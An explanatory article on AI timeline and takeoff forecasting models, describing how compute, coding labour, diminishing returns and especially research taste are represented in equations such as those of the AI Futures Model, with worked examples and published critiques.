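# Modelling research taste and interacting uncertainties in AI timeline forecasts

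## What an AI timeline model calculates

An AI timeline model is a set of equations that uses assumptions about computing power, research effort and the difficulty of further progress to forecast when AI will reach particular levels of capability. Forecasters use these models to estimate when AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers, and how fast AI will advance after that. A timeline is the date by which AI reaches a milestone. Takeoff is the time from automated AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some writers use different start or end points for takeoff, so two published takeoff times may cover different periods.

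### Inputs, milestones and dates

The main input is compute, the processing power that an AI company can buy. Modellers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip, and divide it between training new models, running experiments and running the AIs that help with the work. The next input is labour, which consists of human programmers and researchers plus the share of their work that AI has taken over. Modellers also make assumptions about returns, meaning how much progress a given amount of research produces, and about how capable an AI must be to take over a given job. They can set some of these numbers from data, but many of the rest are educated guesses.

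An AI timeline model calculates dates for milestones in AI capability, two of which matter most here. The first is an Automated Coder, which can replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model takes up much of what follows, gives a test for this in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026): the company would sooner lay off every human software engineer than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can fully automate AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this as the point where a company would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The more advanced milestones are Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks,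 and then superintelligence.

For each milestone, a good model gives a probability distribution over dates rather than a single date, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Forecasters then usually adjust this distribution for factors the model leaves out to produce their all-things-considered forecast.

### Research taste

Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results, as distinct from skill at carrying them out. Suppose two teams are trying to make training cheaper, and each has twenty equally fast programmers and enough compute for fifty experiments a quarter. The first team finds two improvements worth keeping. The second finds six, because it drops proposals that would only confirm what it already knows, stops failing runs early and works out why they failed. The second team is progressing three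 times as fast, and the difference can't be explained by its compute or number of programmers.

Forecasters use "uplift" to mean the factor by which AI speeds up work. If AI help lets programmers finish two weeks of work in one, coding uplift is 2x. Uplift can apply to coding alone or to research as a whole, and the two values can be very different.

### Effective compute, and why ideas get harder to find

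Raw compute is a poor measure of progress, because a company with better methods gets more out of the same chips. Modellers therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields relative to a base year. Suppose a company trains its best model on 100 units of compute in the base year, when software efficiency is 1 by definition. Two years later it has 300 units and methods that need only a quarter of the compute for the same result, so software efficiency is 4. Effective compute is now 1,200, the number of units the company would have needed to train an equally good model with the old methods.

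Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, splits the quantity one step further:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy from the research institute Epoch AI, cites studies from 2020 to 2024 in which software efficiency grew fast enough to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance every 9 to 16 months. Humans did nearly all the research during the period those studies cover.

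Putting all of AI progress on one scale is a strong assumption. The *GATE* paper lists it as a limitation, since an algorithmic improvement may help more at one scale of computing than at another. In its August 2026 revision, the AI Futures Project called the idea that a single compute number determines capability "increasingly fraught". Its model now shows progress by default on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score built from many benchmarks. The change is smaller than it sounds because the model still converts effective compute into index points at a fixed rate, so each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points.

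Software efficiency rises only when researchers find improvements, and they tend to find the easy ones first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* sets this low-hanging-fruit effect against the opposing force, the feedback loop from AI systems that do AI research. *GATE* handles it with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for economic growth in general:

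growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here S is software efficiency and I is investment in software research. θ sets the baseline productivity of that investment, and λ sets how much extra investment helps. If φ is positive, each gain in efficiency makes the next one harder, which economists call fishing out, and if it is negative, old discoveries make new ones easier.

If φ and λ are both 1, for example, a fixed research input that doubles software efficiency in the first year needs two years for the second doubling and four for the third. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the company must double its research input every year. It cannot do that for long by hiring people, but it might with AI labour, so forecasts of takeoff depend heavily on how much AI adds to research and how steeply the difficulty of research rises.

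### Monte Carlo simulation

Nobody knows φ or most of the other values precisely, so a Monte Carlo simulation runs the model many times. Before each run, the computer draws a value for every uncertain parameter from a probability distribution that the modeller has chosen. It then works through the equations and records when each milestone arrives. If 2,000 runs out of 10,000 reach a milestone before 2030, the forecast is a 20% chance by 2030, and the median is the date by which half the runs have reached it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the public version of Davidson's model, uses 10,000 samples for its main results. The spread of dates reflects only the uncertainty that the modeller put into the distributions, so it doesn't account for a wrong equation, which would affect every run.

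### From brain comparisons to a model of taste

In her 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her anchors included the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and the total computation evolution performed in producing that brain. Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts gives a range from 10^24 FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 FLOP at the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra weighted the anchors and projected when someone could afford the computation, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more willingness to spend. Epoch AI gives her median as 2052, with an 8% chance by 2030. Her model used an assumed rate of algorithmic progress and did not represent human or AI researchers, so it could not account for research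 taste.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) used Cotra's distribution of training requirements and added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up the research that produces better AI. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that the later AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the earlier AI, but anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible to him.

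Davidson's report builds up its estimate of takeoff time in stages. With human investment alone, a simple calculation crosses the gap in about eight years. Modelling that investment in more detail, including its bottlenecks, raises the estimate to twelve years, and adding partial automation lowers it to five. The Monte Carlo median is about three years, with a range from 0.8 years at the 10th percentile to 12.5 at the 90th. This last drop occurs partly because the parameters constrain each other. If full automation needs little compute, the gap below it cannot be large. Davidson's median date for AI able to do essentially all cognitive work was 2043, ten years earlier than the figure he gives for biological anchors. He attributes the difference to automation, larger spending on training, and the chance of using enormous amounts of compute to run AIs. His model treats research as a collection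 of tasks that AI takes over as effective compute grows. These tasks presumably include choosing experiments, but the model has no measure of how well anyone does it.

*GATE* followed in March 2025 and built similar calculations into a full model of the economy. A hypothetical planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and other capital. Automation raises output, and some of the gain is reinvested in AI. *GATE* also allows compute used to run a model to substitute for training compute, within limits. In one worked example, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^31 if it can use a hundred times as much compute on a hard task. *GATE* leaves out research taste too. It represents research as total investment, which keeps the equations manageable but means that a million dollars counts the same whether it funds a pointless experiment or a decisive one.

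In April 2025, the research behind the scenario *AI 2027* included a separate estimate for research taste. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divided AI research into experiment selection, which includes interpreting results, and experiment implementation. It started from a superhuman coder, an earlier and more demanding version of the Automated Coder. The company could run thirty copies of it for each human researcher, each working thirty times as fast as the company's top human coder. The forecast estimated how long humans alone would need for each later step, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. It put the speedup at 5x for the superhuman coder and 25x for a superhuman researcher. If the first superhuman coder were not already a superhuman researcher, humans alone would need a median of four years to get from one to the other, which the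 simulation shortened to about 0.3 years.

For taste they drew on a survey of eight acquaintances who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer implied that a company made up entirely of its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as one made up of its median people, and Kokotajlo and Lifland ascribed a factor of 3.25 to experiment selection. Eight friends are thin support for a number this important. Taste also stayed outside the machinery: it shaped the authors' guesses about each milestone, and no equation made it grow. (The companion model for the date of the superhuman coder had its own troubles, among them a neglect of diminishing returns.)

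The same group released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to replace both forecasts. It represents taste as a number that rises with effective compute. The model multiplies this number by experiment throughput, the rate at which a project can run experiments given its coding labour and compute. Better taste therefore makes software efficiency rise faster, which raises effective compute, which improves taste again. In some runs, this loop is strong enough to produce a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last.

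The first version of the model estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The August 2026 revision added coding uplift and company revenue as alternative ways to estimate the date. The forecasts have changed quickly. By the early 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

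### Why the choice of experiments got its own variable

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but they expected research as a whole to go only about 5 times faster, because experiments still have to run and someone still has to read the results and decide what to try next. For example, if a research cycle takes ten days and four of them go to coding, making coding 100 times faster cuts those four days to about an hour, but the other six days remain. Speeding up coding even further could save at most that hour.

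A project with plenty of coders can use its compute somewhat more efficiently. The coders can catch bugs before a run starts, monitor the run and stop it early, or redesign it to be smaller. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a speedup of 1.2 to 2 times from smaller experiments, another 1.2 to 2 times from less waste, and 1.5 to 3 times from concentrating chips on the most valuable project. Once these gains run out, compute becomes the limit and more code doesn't help, so the project has to get more from each run. If the two teams in the earlier example both replace their programmers with AI and both are limited to eighty experiments a quarter, the team with better taste still gets three times as many useful results, and the other team can no longer make up the difference by hiring.

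Taste is probably also harder to automate than coding. Code can be tested quickly, and there is plenty of it to learn from, but nobody has an equally quick test of whether an experiment was worth running. This is a reason to expect a gap between the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a model with only one kind of research labour has no natural way to represent.

Some models have no separate variable for research taste. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper on what follows full automation, uses two inputs, cognitive labour and compute for experiments, and treats a smarter AI as equivalent to more AIs working in parallel. How well this works depends on how far many average researchers can substitute for one with excellent judgement. It also matters whether AIs acquire coding skill and research taste at different times. Kokotajlo and Lifland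 gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already match the best human researchers, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate.

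## How research taste is put into an equation

Research taste has no natural unit. A modeller can count programmers, chips and experiments, but has to invent a scale for how well a team chooses which experiments to run. The choice of scale matters little while AI has ordinary human taste, but a great deal once AI has better taste than any human, because there is no data for that range and the estimated benefit of the extra taste depends entirely on the equation.

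Members of the AI Futures Project have tried three scales for research taste. The earliest, in a small simulation, was the number of candidate experiments a team compares before it picks one. The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* gave each milestone a research speed multiplier that came partly from taste. The current AI Futures Model ranks AIs' taste against that of human researchers, and an AI's rank rises with effective compute.

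### Picking the best of several experiments

Eli Lifland coded the simulation in early 2024. A short description of it, *Pseudocode for the model*, begins with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. For each one, the computer draws an efficiency gain and the number of weeks needed to design it, write the software, run it and analyse the results. These values are lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), so most are modest and a few are very large. Ten research teams work from the pool, each running at most three experiments at once.

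To choose its next experiment, a team with taste T draws T experiments at random and runs the one with the largest gain per week of serial work. A team with a taste of 1 therefore runs whatever it draws. Serial work is the design, programming and analysis that people have to do in sequence. When the team finishes, the model multiplies total algorithmic efficiency by that experiment's gain.

To see how much a higher T helps, suppose that gain per week of work is lognormal with a sigma of 1, so that an experiment one standard deviation above the median is about 2.7 times as good as the median one. The best of several draws then typically falls here:

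| Taste (T) | Best draw, in standard deviations above the median | Value relative to the median experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0x |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8x |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.8x |
| 8 | 1.42 | 4.2x |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.8x |

Each doubling of T improves the typical pick by a smaller percentage than the one before. Going from one draw to two improves it by 76%, and going from eight to sixteen by 41%. A team needs six or seven draws to do 3.7 times better than a random pick, which was the current model's original assumption for the gap between a top researcher and a median one. Improving by another factor of 3.7 takes about 140 draws, and a third such improvement takes more than 13,000, which is more than the whole pool.

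The ranking rule also makes taste depend on coding speed. Suppose one experiment offers a 2% gain for two weeks of work and another offers 6% for ten weeks. A sensible team picks the first, which yields 1% a week against 0.6%. If AI coders then cut the first to one week and the second to two, the second yields 3% a week against 2%, and the team should switch to it. Automating coding therefore changes which experiments are worth running, and a single number for taste can't represent that.

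The simulation is crude in other ways. Every team has the same taste; varying it was planned but not done. The ranking ignores how long an experiment runs on the chips, because simply adding run time to the serial work made the results worse. Teams spend time analysing results but never draw the wrong conclusion from them, so the simulation leaves out part of what people mean by taste.

In this model, a team also always recognises the best of its candidates. If its judgement instead had a correlation of only 0.5 with an experiment's true value, the expected advantage would halve. Sixteen candidates would then put the team 0.88 standard deviations above average, which is less than a perfect judge gets from four. An AI can easily write thousands of proposals, so accurate judgement is probably the scarcer part of AI taste, and T doesn't measure it. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in 2025 that the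 experiment pool had some promise but that they hadn't found time to explore it in detail.

### A multiplier for each milestone

Their own takeoff forecast assigned a research speedup to each milestone without modelling individual experiments. The speedups were 25x for a superhuman researcher, 250x for a "superintelligent AI researcher" and 2,000x for superintelligence.

The step from 25x to 250x comes entirely from taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined the superintelligent AI researcher as twice as far above a company's best researcher as the best is above the median. Because the scale is multiplicative, they applied their 3.25x factor for experiment selection twice, which gives a little over 10, and rounded to 10. For superintelligence they estimated about 1.25 more jumps of that size. That would have multiplied the speed by about 18, but they expected returns to fall and used 8. The speed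 multiplier grows exponentially between milestones, so halfway from 25x to 250x it is about 79x, rather than the 138x that linear growth would give.

Counting in jumps like this assumes that research skill within a company is lognormally distributed, so that a fixed multiple of skill always equals a fixed number of standard deviations. Kokotajlo and Lifland added the assumption that each doubling of total research effort to date multiplies the AI's skill by a constant. Suppose it takes ten years of human research to build an AI as good as the median researcher, and five more to match the best. Those five years raise the total effort by half. To surpass the best researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best, humans would have to raise the total by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years. In the simulation, AI does the work 25 to 250 times faster,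 which shortens the median wait to about 0.3 years.

If a model represents taste as a multiplier on progress, instead of one more task for AI to automate, improvements in taste avoid the limit that applies to faster coding. An AI that chooses experiments three times as valuable triples progress even if every step takes as long as before.

The multipliers combine the effect of taste with other improvements. A superhuman researcher in this forecast also has the superhuman coder's advantages in speed and number of copies. When Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the contributions separately, they allowed 2x to 8x for better taste from a greater quantity of thought and another 1.5x to 5x for better quality of thought. With the other factors, this came to 417x. They thought that was too high and preferred two survey-based methods, which gave about 25x. Quantity and quality of thought both improve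 the same decision about which experiment to run next, so some of the excess may come from counting one improvement twice.

### A scale based on human researchers

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) announced the AI Futures Project's current model. In it, research taste means value per selected experiment, measured relative to the median researcher at a leading company, whose taste is set at 1x. In the original version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7x, a figure from a small survey. Taste is lognormal in the model, so each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.53.

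An AI gets a position on the same scale:

z = slope × log(effective compute) + constant

AI taste = 3.7^(z / 3.1)

Here z is how many standard deviations the AI is above the median human. The modeller chooses the slope and sets the constant by guessing how much taste an AI will have when it becomes an Automated Coder. Because z rises with the logarithm of effective compute and the next line converts z back into a multiple, taste grows as a fixed power of effective compute. With Lifland's median values in December 2025, taste doubled about 0.25 times for each doubling of effective compute, so effective compute had to grow about sixteenfold for taste to double. The model also caps taste, and growth slows as AI approaches the cap.

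*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the project revised these numbers in August 2026 after seeing early results from a taste test by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised both of his numbers, Kokotajlo kept his, and Brendan Halstead chose his first set with the same results in mind. The last column below shows what the slopes imply for an AI that starts at the 25th percentile, where Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to start in their 2025 forecast. The calculation uses 2.1 as the slope underlying the December rate and holds the rest of the model fixed.

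| Forecaster | Taste of top researcher | Slope | Growth in effective compute to go from the 25th to the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August 2026 | 3.7x | 2.1 | about 620x |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 4x | 2.3 | about 350x |
| Halstead | 4.35x | 2.69 | about 150x |
| Kokotajlo | 4x | 3 | about 90x |

So three people who built the same model and saw much of the same evidence differ by a factor of about four over how far effective compute must grow to take an AI from below-average taste to the top of the human range. The two parameters reinforce each other, because a steeper slope moves the AI through the human range faster and a larger gap between median and top makes each standard deviation worth more. Lifland's two small increases together raise the exponent for taste growth by about 16%.

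One advantage of a human scale is that people can check its values against their expectations, which they couldn't do with a bare number such as T = 6. In Kokotajlo's December 2025 run, when AI was making coding about ten times faster, the AIs had the research taste of a median AI company researcher. That sounded about right to him, though this is a weak test.

### From one AI's taste to a company's

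During the transition, a company has human researchers of varying ability alongside AIs, and the model combines their research taste into a single figure. Under the model's assumptions, AIs replace every researcher they surpass, and the figure is the mean taste of the resulting workforce. If an AI reaches 1x, for example, it replaces everyone below 1x, while everyone above 1x keeps working as before.

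With the original lognormal scale, the rule gives these results:

| AI's position among human researchers | AI's taste | Share of researchers replaced | Company's mean taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0% | 1.09x |
| One standard deviation below the median | 0.65x | 16% | 1.11x |
| Median | 1x | 50% | 1.23x |
| One standard deviation above | 1.53x | 84% | 1.59x |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.33x | 98% | 2.34x |
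| 99.9th percentile | 3.7x | 99.9% | 3.7x |

(The mean starts above 1x because a few excellent researchers pull it up.)

The company's taste improves slowly at first because the AI replaces the researchers whose choices contributed least, and it is only slightly better than most of them. An AI with median taste makes half the researchers redundant but improves the company's taste by only 12%. Raising the AI's taste by one standard deviation adds 30%, and raising it by a second adds 47%. After that, the company relies almost entirely on the AI's taste, and each further standard deviation adds the full 53%.

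If the rule is right, small effects on research today are poor evidence that AI taste is improving slowly. An AI's taste could improve steadily from the bottom of the profession to the middle while barely changing the company's results, even though the same amount of improvement from the middle upwards would change them greatly.

### Kwa's objections

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, visited the modellers and then posted a summary of the equations and a list of doubts in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Lifland answered several of the doubts there.

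Kwa doubted that a mean is the right way to combine the taste of a company's researchers. The top 0.3% of researchers probably contribute more than 0.3% of the total, because they set directions that other people follow. Under the model's mean, three people with 3.7x taste in a company of 1,000 account for only about 1% of the total. Lifland agreed that the simplest change would be to replace the mean, and said the team had intended to do this but ran out of time. A faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls, which he expected to be complicated.

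As a rough calculation, suppose the top 1% of researchers decide how to use half of the experiment compute, and the others share the rest equally. Weighted by compute, the company's taste is then about 2.1x before any AI arrives, because the best researchers already control so much of the compute. An AI with median taste improves it by about 3%, compared with 12% under the plain mean. An AI that matches the top researcher improves it by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 3.4 under the plain mean. If Kwa is right about leaders, the model therefore overstates what a company gains from automating taste within the human range, and the gain comes even later.

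Lifland pointed out that the model also leaves out humans and AIs improving each other's choices, an omission that probably works in the opposite direction. In the model, a researcher who is better than the AI gets no help from it, and one who is slightly worse contributes nothing. In practice, an AI might write two hundred proposals and an experienced researcher might throw out the ones that can't work, so that together they choose better than either would alone. A company could get useful research taste from AI this way well before the AI matched its median researcher.

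Kwa also wondered whether coding and taste are separate skills or two ends of a range from small tasks to large ones. A programmer looking for a bug has to decide which test to run first, and a research director makes a similar decision with more at stake. If they are two ends of one range, an AI good enough to replace every programmer would already have a good deal of taste, and the model should not let the two vary as independently as it does. The modellers partly allow for this by correlating the parameters for coding progress and taste progress. Kwa's own forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), leaves taste out.

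Kwa's most serious doubt was about the scale far above the human range. At nine standard deviations above the median, it gives a taste of 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50x, and Kwa said he had no idea whether someone that far out would really find research ideas 50 times better. This matters because a superintelligent AI researcher would be at roughly that level. The top human is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the definition of a superintelligent AI researcher adds twice that distance again. No human population could confirm the 50x figure, since on a bell curve only about one person in nine billion billion is nine standard deviations above the median.

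Lifland replied that the limit on taste makes growth slower than exponential in practice, but that he considered the exponential a good approximation around the human range. He cited a survey of twelve people, which he said to take "with a huge grain of salt". From their answers, he compared the average gain in taste per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the average between the median and the top. The ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind, so the gain per standard deviation seems roughly constant in the upper half of the profession. This supports using the scale up to about three standard deviations, but extending it over the next six is still an assumption.

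In their 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that experiment selection alone leaves at least 1,000x of headroom above the best humans. They saw no sharp diminishing returns near the top of the human range and no reason to think that humans are close to the limits of intelligence. They guessed that a thousand Earths, or a million, would contain somebody with about ten times the taste of today's best researchers. Their later scale implies a smaller gain. If one researcher in a thousand has 3.7x taste, then one in a million has about 7.5x and one in a billion about 12.7x, so searching through a thousand times as many people doubles the best taste available, and searching through a million times as many raises it by a factor of 3.4. AI companies hire selectively, so the spread among their staff may understate the spread among everyone else, but a tenfold gain still needs more extreme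 outliers than the scale produces. The case for enormous headroom therefore has to rest on the ways AI can differ from people, which can't be inferred from the human distribution.

Lifland's old experiment pool can be used to check the 50x figure. With a sigma of 1, a team would have to pick the best of more than 13,000 experiments, without error, to do 50 times better than a random choice. Taste would keep growing at the rate the current model assumes only if the pool had a much longer tail. In a Pareto distribution, for instance, the best of T draws grows as a fixed power of T, with no slowdown. How much taste can improve therefore depends on how valuable the best undiscovered experiments are, as well as on how clever the AI is. If most of the remaining improvements in AI training are small, even an AI that judges experiments perfectly will run out of good ones to choose.

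### Taste as a stock of experience

Oliver Sourbut, an AI researcher, made a more basic criticism in the same comments. He thought the model treated taste as a "generic competence" that increases with an AI's capability. In his account, taste is a learned feel for which experiments are likely to be informative. People get it by running experiments, or second-hand from textbooks, notes and conversations with experts. It also goes out of date as a field moves on to larger models and different data. Researchers then meet conditions unlike the ones they learned from, and their instincts gradually become less reliable until they have to rely on trial and error again.

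Taste would then behave like a stock that experience fills and progress drains. Sourbut gave no equation, but a simple version would be:

yearly change in taste = (learning per experiment × experiments per year) − (share of taste that goes out of date × current taste)

Suppose a team's experiments add 30 units of taste a year, and a third of its taste goes out of date each year. Its stock of taste settles at 90 units, where gains and losses balance. Now suppose AI coders let the team run twice as many experiments, and the field therefore moves twice as fast. The team gains 60 units a year but loses two-thirds of its stock each year, so it still settles at 90. To end up with better taste, it must learn more from each experiment or acquire instincts that stay useful for longer.

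The AI Futures Model has no such balance. If a company trains an AI with more effective compute, the AI has better taste from the start, whether or not anyone has run experiments in the new conditions. This may work well enough while effective compute and the number of experiments rise together. But during takeoff, when software improves quickly on a nearly fixed supply of chips, effective compute could rise faster than the number of experiments. In Sourbut's account, a shortage of experiment compute would then limit both how many experiments the AIs can run and how much taste they can acquire, and each limit would slow progress. But thousands of copies of an AI can share what each learns, which human researchers do slowly and badly. If sharing works well, AI taste could grow faster than a power law fitted to past models implies.

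Extra thinking can make up for some missing experience. A fast AI can generate more candidate plans and choose the best, or combine parts of several and refine the result. Sourbut suspected that the benefit falls off sharply until new results come in. In the table for the experiment pool, each doubling of the number of candidates likewise adds less.

A forecast based on Sourbut's account would need estimates that the current model doesn't use. One is how much taste an AI gains per experiment, perhaps estimated separately for learning during training and learning from material in its context. Textbooks and interviews with experts would give the AI some initial taste, but Sourbut expected this to be a one-time boost, so its size matters less than how long it lasts. The model would also need an estimate of how much extra thinking helps, and a way to represent research that makes AIs learn from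 fewer examples. Such research may progress at a different rate from work on training efficiency, partly because it is harder to tell when it has succeeded.

The rate at which taste goes out of date is probably the most important of these numbers, and researchers could measure it. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested a training exercise in which an AI whose training data ended six months ago has to predict the most promising research breakthroughs since then. Repeating the exercise with gaps of three, twelve and twenty-four months would show how quickly the AI's judgement worsens as the field changes.

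## How taste, coding, compute and diminishing returns interact

In the AI Futures Model, each software improvement makes AI better at research but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Takeoff speed depends largely on which effect is stronger, and the two are nearly equal with the modellers' original median values.

### The equations

The model works through five steps, then repeats them with the new values:

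coding labour: L = (average of G^ρc over all coding tasks)^(1/ρc)

experiment throughput: X = [a × (K^ζ)^ρx + (1 − a) × (L^λ)^ρx]^(1/ρx)

research effort: RE = T × X

software efficiency: dS/dt = S^(1−β) × RE

effective compute: E = C × S

Here dS/dt is the rate at which software efficiency is rising. The values below are defaults or medians from the December 2025 version.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
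|---|---|---|
| G | Labour going into one coding task, human and AI combined | calculated |
| ρc | How well extra work on one coding task makes up for a shortage on another | −2 |
| λ | Returns to adding coders in parallel | 0.5 |
| K | Compute for experiments | projected |
| ζ | Returns to adding experiment compute | 0.65 |
| ρx | How well coding labour and experiment compute replace each other | −0.155 |
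| a | Weight on compute, as against coding | depends on other estimates |
| T | Research taste of the company as a whole | calculated |
| β | How quickly software improvements get harder to find | about 0.315 |
| C | Compute for training | projected |
| m | Doublings of AI taste per doubling of effective compute | about 0.248 |

The last symbol, m, completes the feedback loop by linking E to an AI's taste. When E doubles, taste grows by a factor of 2^m, or about 1.19. E also determines which coding tasks AI can do.

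### Coding labour

Coding tasks in the model range from easy to very hard, and AI can't do a task until effective compute reaches that task's threshold. AI then does the task somewhat faster than a human would, and keeps getting faster as effective compute rises. The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which by default levels off at 105% because a curve that levelled off at 100% would always leave a few tasks for humans. Kwa, whose simpler model for METR never reaches full automation, finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

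A ρc of −2 means that coding tasks substitute poorly for one another. Extra unit tests, for example, do little for a project if nobody can repair its data pipeline. As AI takes over some tasks, the human programmers in the model therefore move to the rest. If AI could do half the tasks instantly and for free, the programmers could put twice as much work into the other half, and total coding labour would rise by a factor of 2.8. The factor would be 32 with 90% of the tasks automated and 1,000 with 99%.

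Kwa's model allows no substitution, so the same three cases give factors of 2, 10 and 100. The two assumptions give nearly the same results at today's levels of automation, but near full automation their results differ by a factor of ten.

The actual gains are smaller because AI coders also use compute. The model splits a company's compute between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed percentages. The modellers considered having the company choose the best split but weren't sure what it should optimise for. For example, if the aim is to have the most capable AI possible on 31 December, the company should spend all its compute on experiments until some date and then all of it on training, which is unrealistic.

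### Experiments need coders and chips

The model next discounts coding labour because programmers working in parallel duplicate work and wait for each other. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as much coding labour is worth only ten times as much. Compute also has diminishing returns, but they are milder. With ζ at 0.65, ten times the compute is worth about 4.5 times as much.

The throughput equation combines coding labour and compute. The modellers set its parameters by asking how fast research would go in extreme cases, such as with unlimited coding labour. Their 90% range for that case is 2 to 201 times the normal rate, so the weight a is very uncertain. The table below gives coding and compute equal weight, keeps compute fixed and again assumes that AI does its share of the coding instantly.

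| Share of coding tasks automated | Coding labour | After the penalty for parallel work | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 90% | 32x | 5.6x | 2.2x |
| 99% | 1,000x | 32x | 4.5x |

With these weights, unlimited coding labour would raise throughput about 87 times, but getting even halfway to that ceiling would take over a trillion times today's coding labour. In practice, extra coding stops helping much well below the ceiling. Doubling throughput takes about 19 times as much coding labour, or about ten times as much experiment compute. Doubling taste raises research effort as much as doubling throughput does, because the model multiplies the two. Takeoff in the model therefore depends heavily on taste.

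Kwa's model combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, the case where ρx is zero. Lifland objected that this would allow infinite progress if compute became infinite while labour stayed the same. Kwa didn't find that so implausible, since a company with infinite compute might reach superintelligence within weeks. He also noted that the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period that matters. The choice of function does seem minor within that range. In the 99% row above, Cobb-Douglas would give 5.6x instead of 4.5x.

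He was more worried about using the throughput equation for superhuman researchers at all. The modellers' estimates are about human teams with more coders or chips. A superhuman AI might run each experiment with less compute, or coordinate its copies so well that the penalty for parallel work mostly disappears. The modellers agreed that AIs should ideally have a different penalty from humans. Kwa wasn't sure whether changing it would differ in practice from giving the AI more taste.

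### The taste-only singularity

Dividing the software equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate of S = S^(−β) × RE

With β at 0.315, each doubling of software efficiency (S) lowers the growth rate by about 20%, so research effort has to rise by 24% per doubling to keep progress at the same pace.

Suppose now that AI has taken over all the research, and that compute and coding labour have both stopped growing. Only taste can still improve. Since training compute is fixed, effective compute rises in step with S, and taste grows as S^m. The growth rate is then:

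growth rate of S = constant × S^(m−β)

If m is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, which is the taste-only singularity. If m is smaller, the growth rate falls. At the median values, doubling S raises taste by 19%, less than the 24% needed to keep the growth rate constant, so progress slows.

Researchers notice a doubling of taste more readily than a doubling of S, because research then goes twice as fast. Taste doubles when S has grown by a factor of 2^(1/m). Over that stretch the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^((m−β)/m), and the time needed for the next doubling changes by the inverse:

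time for next doubling of taste ÷ time for last one = 2^(β/m − 1)

In the median case β/m is about 1.27, and each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* implied a ratio of about 0.7, which corresponds to a β/m of 0.49. Its ratio ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 because it used different returns at different stages. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 45 months at a ratio of 1.2 and about 17 months at 0.7. At 0.7, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months, which is why the word "singularity" is used, but the model's cap on taste prevents this.

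The ratio can't fall below 0.5 in this model, since it equals 0.5 when β is zero and improvements don't get harder to find. The modellers count this as a limitation, though not a severe one, because at a constant ratio of 0.5, taste would become infinite in twice the time the first doubling takes.

With Lifland's original parameters, doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and 17% of simulations are at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*. The median run slows down, but a modest change to m or β would reverse that, and the August 2026 taste values bring changes of this size. If β stays at 0.315, Lifland's new values raise m to about 0.29 and lower the ratio from 1.2 to 1.07. Halstead's values give a ratio of 0.92 and Kokotajlo's give 0.89. The three ratios are therefore on both sides of 1 but fairly close to it, and a ratio of 0.9 produces a much gentler acceleration than in *AI 2027*.

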